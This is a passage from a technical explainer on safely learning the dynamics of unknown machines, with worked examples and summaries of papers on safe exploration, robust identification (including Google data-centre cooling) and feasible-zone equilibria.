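The proof that the feasible set shrinks to the accurate model relies on counting the wrong models, so it works only for a finite list. If the braking strength could be any number from 4 to 8 m/s², the list would be infinite, and infinitely many wrong values could remain consistent with every observation. In that case, the learner can store a region of possible parameter values instead. Each observation rules out part of the region, and the size of the remaining region measures progress. The adaptive shield of Feng and colleagues, whose bounds tighten, is one such method.

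### One unknown number

A machine with one state variable x and one unknown parameter a is enough to show what changes. At each step,

xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + w

where a is a fixed number between −2 and 2, and w is noise of at most 0.05 in either direction. The machine is safe as long as x stays between −1 and 1. Before each test the learner sets x to a value of its choice, lets the machine run for one step and reads the new x exactly.

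In the worst case the step ends at a distance of 2|x| + 0.05 from zero, so the first test is safe if |x| ≤ 0.475. Suppose the true value of a is 1.2 and the noise is zero. Then x moves from 0.475 to 0.57. The learner does not know that the noise was zero, so it can conclude only that 0.475a is between 0.52 and 0.62. So a is between 1.095 and 1.305, within about 0.105 of its true value, and the next test is safe if |x| ≤ 0.728. The table continues this process, with every test at the safe limit and zero noise.

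| Test | Starting x | Remaining range of a | Width of range | Next safe limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | −2 to 2 | 4 | 0.475 |
| 1 | 0.475 | 1.095 to 1.305 | 0.211 | 0.728 |
| 2 | 0.728 | 1.131 to 1.269 | 0.137 | 0.749 |
| 3 | 0.749 | 1.133 to 1.267 | 0.134 | 0.750 |

The limit on safe starts approaches 0.75 and never passes it, although a learner that knew a could safely start from 0.79. A test from x determines a to within 0.05/x. After a test from 0.75, the largest value of a still possible is 1.267, which allows starts only up to 0.75. Smaller starts are less informative (a test from 0.1 would determine a only to within 0.5), and larger ones are forbidden.

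Nonzero noise can help the learner more than zero noise. If w is −0.05 in a test from a positive x, the reading is lower, the upper end of the range falls to exactly 1.2, and 0.79 becomes safe at once. If w is always +0.05, tests from positive starts allow at most 0.71, but one test from a negative start gives the exact upper end. The learner should therefore test from both sides, although this gains nothing when the noise is zero.

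The definition of an experiment also has to change. In a continuum, a test can be certain to contradict some models and still remove only a tiny part of the range, so an er of 1 could keep the learner testing for gains in the fourth decimal place. The designers could instead require each experiment to cut the range by a minimum amount. Whatever the noise, a test from x leaves a range no wider than 0.1/x. If an experiment must be certain to cut the width by 10 percent, the second test in the table qualifies and the third does not, so the learner stops experimenting after two. The minimum cut also gives a replacement for k, the number of wrong models, because at most 33 such experiments are needed to bring the width from 4 down to 0.13.

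With several parameters, the size of a region of possible models is harder to define. A region of possible brake and engine strengths could have almost no area and still span every possible brake strength. The designers should therefore measure the region's width in the direction that limits what the car may do.

### What counts as learning safely

*Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2024) treats the same problem for machines with many state variables. The learner again chooses only where to start the machine. An unknown function f* maps each state to the next, and the learner begins with a set U₀ of functions that includes f*. After k observed trajectories, Uₖ contains the functions in U₀ that fit all of them. A starting state is T-step safe if the machine stays within the safety region for T steps under every function in Uₖ. The set of these states is the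 jointly safe set with starting states in place of actions.

Safe learning then means choosing a sequence of starts that meets two conditions:

- Safety: each start is T-step safe, given the trajectories observed before it.
- Learning: at the end, every remaining function predicts the next state to within a chosen accuracy ε̄, for every start that is truly T-step safe.

The second condition requires accuracy only where the machine can safely go. In the scalar example with zero noise, the error in a settles at 0.067. This produces an error of 0.053 in the next state at x = 0.79, so the learner can reach an accuracy of 0.06 but not 0.05.

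For some machines, no sequence of starts meets both conditions, so safe learning is impossible. A longer horizon T only adds restrictions, so if safe learning is impossible for T = 1, it is impossible for every T.

### Finding the next safe test

In the linear case, a system in state x moves next to A·x, where A is an unknown n × n matrix. Linear inequalities describe both the safety region and the initial set of matrices. The learner seeks the lowest-cost start x for which A·x is safe under every remaining A, which imposes one condition for each of infinitely many matrices.

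Ahmadi and colleagues remove the infinity with linear programming duality. In the scalar example, take any two non-negative numbers μ₁ and μ₂ with μ₁ − μ₂ = x. Since a ≤ 2 and −a ≤ 2,

a·x = μ₁·a + μ₂·(−a) ≤ 2μ₁ + 2μ₂

so a single pair of numbers limits a·x for every possible a. Duality guarantees that the best pair gives the exact worst case and not just an upper bound. For x = 0.475 the best pair is 0.475 and 0, which gives 0.95, and the noise brings the total to 1. The computer can search for x and the multipliers together, and the whole problem becomes one linear program, a kind that standard software solves quickly. With bounded noise or disturbances the program gains a few terms and is still exact.

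The learning algorithm assumes exact readings and no disturbances. It repeats the following steps at most n times:

1. If only one matrix remains, return it.
2. Find the cheapest safe start. If it is not a combination of earlier starts (a sum of multiples of them), use it.
3. Otherwise, look for any safe start that is not such a combination, and move a small fraction ε of the way from the cheapest start towards it.
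4. If there is none, report that safe learning is impossible.

A linear map is determined by its values on n linearly independent starts, so after n rounds the learner can solve for A. If the algorithm stops at step 4, every safe start is a linear combination of earlier ones, so all the remaining matrices give the same prediction for it and no further safe test can separate them. The certificate therefore proves that the learner cannot safely narrow down the matrices any further, and µlearning has no such proof.

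The safety constraint never increases the number of trajectories needed for learning. Even without it, a learner needs n trajectories if the true matrix lies in the interior of the initial set. But this result depends largely on exact readings. Without noise, one test from 0.475 in the scalar example would give a = 0.57/0.475 = 1.2 and end the search.

A two-variable example from the paper shows why the learner must use each result before choosing the next test. Both variables have to stay between 1 and 3. The diagonal entries of A lie between 1 and 2, and the off-diagonal entries lie between 0 and 1. The true rows of A are (1, 0) and (1, 1).

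At first only the start (1, 1) is safe, because the first variable could become 2x₁ + x₂, which already equals 3 at that point. The machine moves from (1, 1) to (1, 2). The entries of the first row therefore add up to 1, and since the first entry is at least 1, the row must be (1, 0). The entries of the second row add up to 2, so it could be (1, 1), (0, 2) or anything between them. The start (2, 1) is now safe, because the first variable would stay at 2 and the second would end between 2 and 3. The machine moves from (2, 1) to (2, 3), so the second row must be (1, 1). A learner that had to fix all its tests in advance could only have repeated (1, 1), and would never have found A.

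If the designers know only that A rearranges the n variables in some order, there are n! candidate matrices, or about 3.6 million for ten variables. Checking them one by one, as µlearning does, would be slow, but Ahmadi and colleagues give a linear program whose size grows only polynomially with n.

### What the tests cost

Ahmadi and colleagues give each start x a cost c(x), which might reflect the energy it needs, and would like to minimise the total cost. That is impossible without knowing A beforehand, because the result of each test determines which later tests are safe. Their greedy algorithm instead picks the safe start with the lowest cost each time. The fraction ε in step 3 should be small, since it moves the start away from the lowest-cost one, but if it is too small, the starts are nearly dependent and the final calculation becomes numerically unreliable.

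They compared the greedy learner with an offline learner that picks all its starts from the initial safe set. In one example with four state variables, each variable had to stay within ±1 and each entry of A within ±4. The cost was minus the sum of the first two variables, so lower is better. In the initial safe set, the absolute values of the four variables added up to at most 0.25. The offline learner's total cost over four tests was about −1, while the greedy learner reached −1.64 because its later tests could use a larger safe set. Over 100 random cases, the averages were −1.22 for the greedy learner and −0.77 for the offline one.

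A learner that knew A from the start could not have done better than −3.18 on average. Any learner that does not know A may fall far short of this figure, so it is a poor measure of how much the greedy choice loses. The greedy rule also ignores what a test would make possible later, as did the greedy learner that put off the ice test. Ahmadi and colleagues do not establish how far the rule's cost can be from the best achievable.

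### Longer runs and curved dynamics

One-step safety protects the machine only if someone can stop or reset it after each step. The scalar machine with a = 1.2, left alone at 0.475, would pass 1 on its fifth step.

Two-step safety requires x, A·x and A²·x all to be safe. The last is quadratic in A, so ordinary linear programming no longer works. If the initial set is an ellipsoid, the S-lemma can replace each condition that must hold for every A in the set with the condition that a single multiplier exists. The result is a semidefinite program, a generalisation of a linear program that computers can still solve efficiently. Each trajectory now contains two transitions, so n/2 trajectories, rounded up, are enough to identify almost every matrix. The exceptions include the identity matrix, under which the machine never moves, so the second transition repeats the first. Ahmadi and colleagues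 do not expect an exact method of this kind for three or more steps.

If the machine must stay safe forever, the problem is NP-hard even when the learner knows A, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. The paper instead uses a smaller set that is certain to be safe. It also assumes that every matrix in the initial set is stable, so the state eventually shrinks towards zero from any starting point. The scalar example fails this condition because a could be 2. When the condition holds, one trajectory of n steps is almost always enough to identify A.

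A longer horizon can lower the cost of learning, even though it shrinks the safe set. In 100 random cases with two state variables, the average cost was 3.53 for one-step learning, 1.95 for two-step learning and 2.02 for infinite-step learning. One-step learning required two starts, each of which added to the cost, while the other methods required one.

For nonlinear machines, Ahmadi and colleagues add an unknown function g(x) to A·x and assume a limit on its size, such as γ times a power of the size of x. The learner can treat g as a disturbance whose limit depends on the state, so each reading restricts A to matrices whose predictions are within that limit of the reading. The one-step safe set can still be computed exactly, but the region of possible matrices may no longer shrink to a single matrix. In a four-variable example with γ = 0.1, the safe set after 30 tests was close to the one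 they would get if they knew A exactly.

The prior limits also help fit a curve to the data. In the same test, a polynomial fitted to eight safe readings had a typical error of 0.085 on new points when the fit was constrained by the limits, and 0.257 when it was not.

Over an infinite horizon, the method tolerates much less nonlinearity. In a two-variable example, it found a usable safe set for γ = 0.02 and γ = 0.04, but at γ = 0.06 the only safe starting state was zero. The approximation did not cause this. One matrix in the set shrank some states by only 5 percent per step, so a nonlinear term of 5.5 percent was enough to make them grow.

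The main obstacle to using these results on a car is that they assume the learner can freely choose the starting state. A car has to be driven to a state such as 10 m/s at 25 m from an obstacle, and that drive must also be safe. Ahmadi and colleagues extend the one-step method to machines with m control inputs, where the learner chooses both an input and a starting state and needs at most n + m measurements. The learner must still be able to start in any chosen state, and they have not extended this version to longer horizons.

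### Safe balls of actions

In *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization*, Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues (2017) take the starting state as given and look for safe actions. They worked at Google and were motivated by the problem of cooling its data centres, where fans and water flow must keep the air below a temperature limit. The next state is A·x + B·u plus normally distributed noise, where x is the current state, u is the action, and the matrices A and B are unknown.

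The method needs one action that operators already know is safe to repeat indefinitely. In a data centre, that could be running the fans and pumps very high, which is expensive but keeps the air cool. The learner then considers a ball of actions, made up of every action within a distance δ of this nominal one. The ball is safe if every sequence of actions from it keeps the state within its limits for T steps. The learner may then explore inside the ball without checking each action.

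A simplified room shows how the ball grows. Let x be the temperature above a target, with a limit of 5, and let

xₜ₊₁ = 0.9xₜ + 1 − b·u

where b is the strength of the cooling and the nominal action is u = 1. If b could be as low as 0.8, the weakest cooling in the ball gives 0.9x + 0.2 + 0.8δ, which never exceeds 5 as long as δ ≤ 0.375. Once data have shown that b is at least 0.95, δ can rise to 0.47.

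To describe what the data show, Lu and colleagues estimate A and B by least squares and draw a second ball around the estimate, this time in the space of matrices. With probability of about 1 − α, the true matrices lie within a distance of

ε = σ·√(d·q/(n·λ))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, d the number of state variables, n the number of observations, and q a constant from the chi-squared distribution that depends on α. The number λ measures how much the data varied in the direction where they varied least. Quadrupling the amount of data halves ε if the learner keeps varying its actions. The formula comes from a large-sample approximation, so it is less reliable early on, when the learner most depends on it.

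Checking one step is easy, because the worst prediction for a state variable is the estimated one plus ε times the length of the vector made up of x and u. (The printed formula also multiplies the estimate by ε, which must be a slip.) But one-step checks are not enough, because an action's effect can be delayed. In one of the paper's examples, the first variable starts at 0.5 and must stay at or below 1. An action moves it to 0.25, which looks harmless, but also sets the second variable to 1. One step later the first variable is 9/8 whatever the learner does.

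"Safe Active Experimentation to Identify an Unknown System" checks a whole trajectory by looking for the matrices and actions within the two balls that push a state variable highest. A formula that bounds this worst case turned out to be too cautious, so an algorithm called SafeBall searches for the worst case numerically. It starts from random values and improves A, B and the actions in turn. If it finds a violation, the ball is unsafe. An outer search adjusts δ to find the largest ball in which SafeBall finds no violation.

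A pass from SafeBall can be wrong, because the search may stop at a local maximum and miss a worse case elsewhere. Restarting the search from many random points lowers this risk but does not remove it.

Lu and colleagues tested the method on a simplified model of one fan unit, with five state variables, two controls (fan speed and water flow) and a 30-second time step. They measured how the largest safe ball changes with ε, and compared exploring within a single ball to exploring within several, each around a different action that had passed the check. Using several balls gave more varied data, and the learner needed fewer samples to reach the same accuracy.

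These tests required safety only in expectation, meaning that the average predicted state respects the limit. If that average sits exactly on the limit, noise will push the real state over it half the time. The method can add a margin for noise, but the chance of a violation still grows over repeated runs. That may be acceptable for a data centre where briefly exceeding the temperature limit does little harm.

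### Statistical models of unknown functions

Many machines are nonlinear, and their designers cannot always write a family of equations with a few unknown numbers. A statistical model can instead predict the next state with a margin of error that is small near past data and large elsewhere.

*ActSafe* (Yarden As and colleagues, ICLR 2025) uses such a model pessimistically to judge safety and optimistically to choose among safe plans. A plan qualifies only if it meets the constraints under all the dynamics within the margins. Among the plans that qualify, ActSafe picks the one that would do best if the uncertainty turned out favourably, which during exploration means the one that would yield the most information. SageDynX, by Prajapat and colleagues, combines pessimism and optimism in a similar way.

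If the dynamics and constraints are regular enough and the margins contain the truth, ActSafe is safe while it learns, with high probability, and finds a nearly optimal policy in finite time. A practical version uses neural networks and can learn from camera images. It did well on standard benchmarks where exploration is difficult, but it is hard to verify that a neural network's margins contain the truth.

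*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Luc Brogat-Motte and colleagues, 2025) studies machines whose motion is random, so the same control can lead to different paths. The learner starts with a set of controls known to be safe, estimates the dynamics from observed paths, and adds a control to the set once its error bounds show that the control is safe. The safety guarantee requires smooth dynamics, and the estimates improve faster when the dynamics are smoother. After training, the designers can use the model to check a control that the learner never tried.

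### How far safe exploration can reach

All these methods use data gathered in a safe region to enlarge that region. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) ask where this process ends. Their machine has no randomness, and the learner can start it in any state but cannot stop it early, so after every action there must still be a way to stay safe forever.

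Their *uncertain model* assigns to each state and action a set of possible next states, which must include the true one. A *feasible zone* is a set of state–action pairs that meets two conditions. Every state in it satisfies the constraint, and every next state that the model considers possible has at least one action in the zone as well. The union of all such zones is the maximum feasible zone for that model. Their algorithm, safe equilibrium exploration (SEE), alternates between two steps:

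1. Compute the maximum feasible zone under the current model.
2. Explore the whole zone, and remove every next state that the results rule out.

Inside the zone, the second step leaves only the true next state for each pair. If that were all it did, the zone could never grow, because the model outside it would stay the same. Yang and colleagues prove that the zone can grow only if data from inside it narrow down what happens outside, which requires the dynamics to be continuous in some way. They use a Lipschitz constant L, which means that the same action leads to next states at most L times as far apart as the starting states. Suppose an action leaves the machine at position 10, and L is 2. From position 11, the same action must then lead somewhere between 8 and 12. If L is 3, the range is 7 to 13, so the action is forbidden if the machine must not go past 12.

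They prove that, from one round to the next, the model's sets never grow and the zone never shrinks. Once a round changes neither, the two are in equilibrium, so the zone is the largest that the model allows and the model is the most precise that data from the zone allow. With finitely many states and actions, SEE reaches this equilibrium in finitely many rounds.

An equilibrium may still be smaller than the largest zone that is safe under the true dynamics. Beyond its edge, the Lipschitz limit may allow dangerous next states that the learner could rule out only by taking a forbidden action. The scalar example stops at 0.75 for a similar reason, though there noise keeps the range from shrinking. By the paper's definition, the largest truly safe zone, with exact knowledge inside it, is always an equilibrium too. A learner that starts with a small zone stops at the smallest equilibrium, though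 there may be larger ones it could maintain if it were already there.

A second shortfall is that SEE may keep some impossible next states. Removing all of them would require checking which next states belong to some complete function that respects L, which is at least as hard as finding cliques in a graph, an NP-hard problem. SEE instead compares next states only in pairs, so it never removes a possible one as long as L is large enough.

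Yang and colleagues tested SEE on three simulated machines: a double integrator (a point whose speed the learner controls by accelerating it), a pendulum, and a unicycle that must steer around an obstacle. For the first two, the learner began with exact knowledge of a small region around the resting point. The last column of the table gives the size of the final zone as a share of the true maximum.

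| Machine and setting | Rounds | Share of true maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Double integrator, L = 1.73 (exact) | 8 | 100% |
| Double integrator, L = 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| Double integrator, L = 2.00 | 2 | 1.1% |
| Double integrator, known states within 1 instead of 2 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Pendulum, L = 3 | 14 | 52% |
| Pendulum, known states within 4 instead of 3 | 7 | 63% |
| Pendulum, L = 4 | 1 | 8.6% |
| Unicycle, L = 3 | 10 | 96% |

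There were no constraint violations. On the pendulum, the zone stopped at about half the maximum, and Yang and colleagues could not tell how much of this was due to the equilibrium itself and how much to the pairwise check.

The double integrator results are more worrying for a designer. Raising L from 1.90 to 2.00 shrank the final zone from everything to almost nothing, and slightly shrinking the region of initial knowledge had the same effect. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with an L that is too high and lowering it until the result is reasonable, without going below the true value. But if exploration stalls at 2.00 and succeeds at 1.90, a designer who doesn't know the true value can't tell whether 1.90 is still above it. If L is too low, SEE can remove the true next state, and the safety guarantee fails just as it does when µlearning removes the accurate model.

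They also suggest estimating L from the steepest changes in recorded data. But the data only cover states the machine has already visited, and the dynamics may be steeper elsewhere, such as when a tyre starts to slip. The estimate therefore needs a generous margin, and the double integrator example did not allow one.

SEE also requires a lot of computation. It stores every combination of state and action on a grid, and the time for the second step can grow with the cube of the number of combinations. For a machine with two state variables and one control, halving the grid spacing gives about 8 times as many combinations, so the second step could take about 512 times as long. For larger machines, Yang and colleagues propose neural networks, which would replace the exact check with an approximate one.
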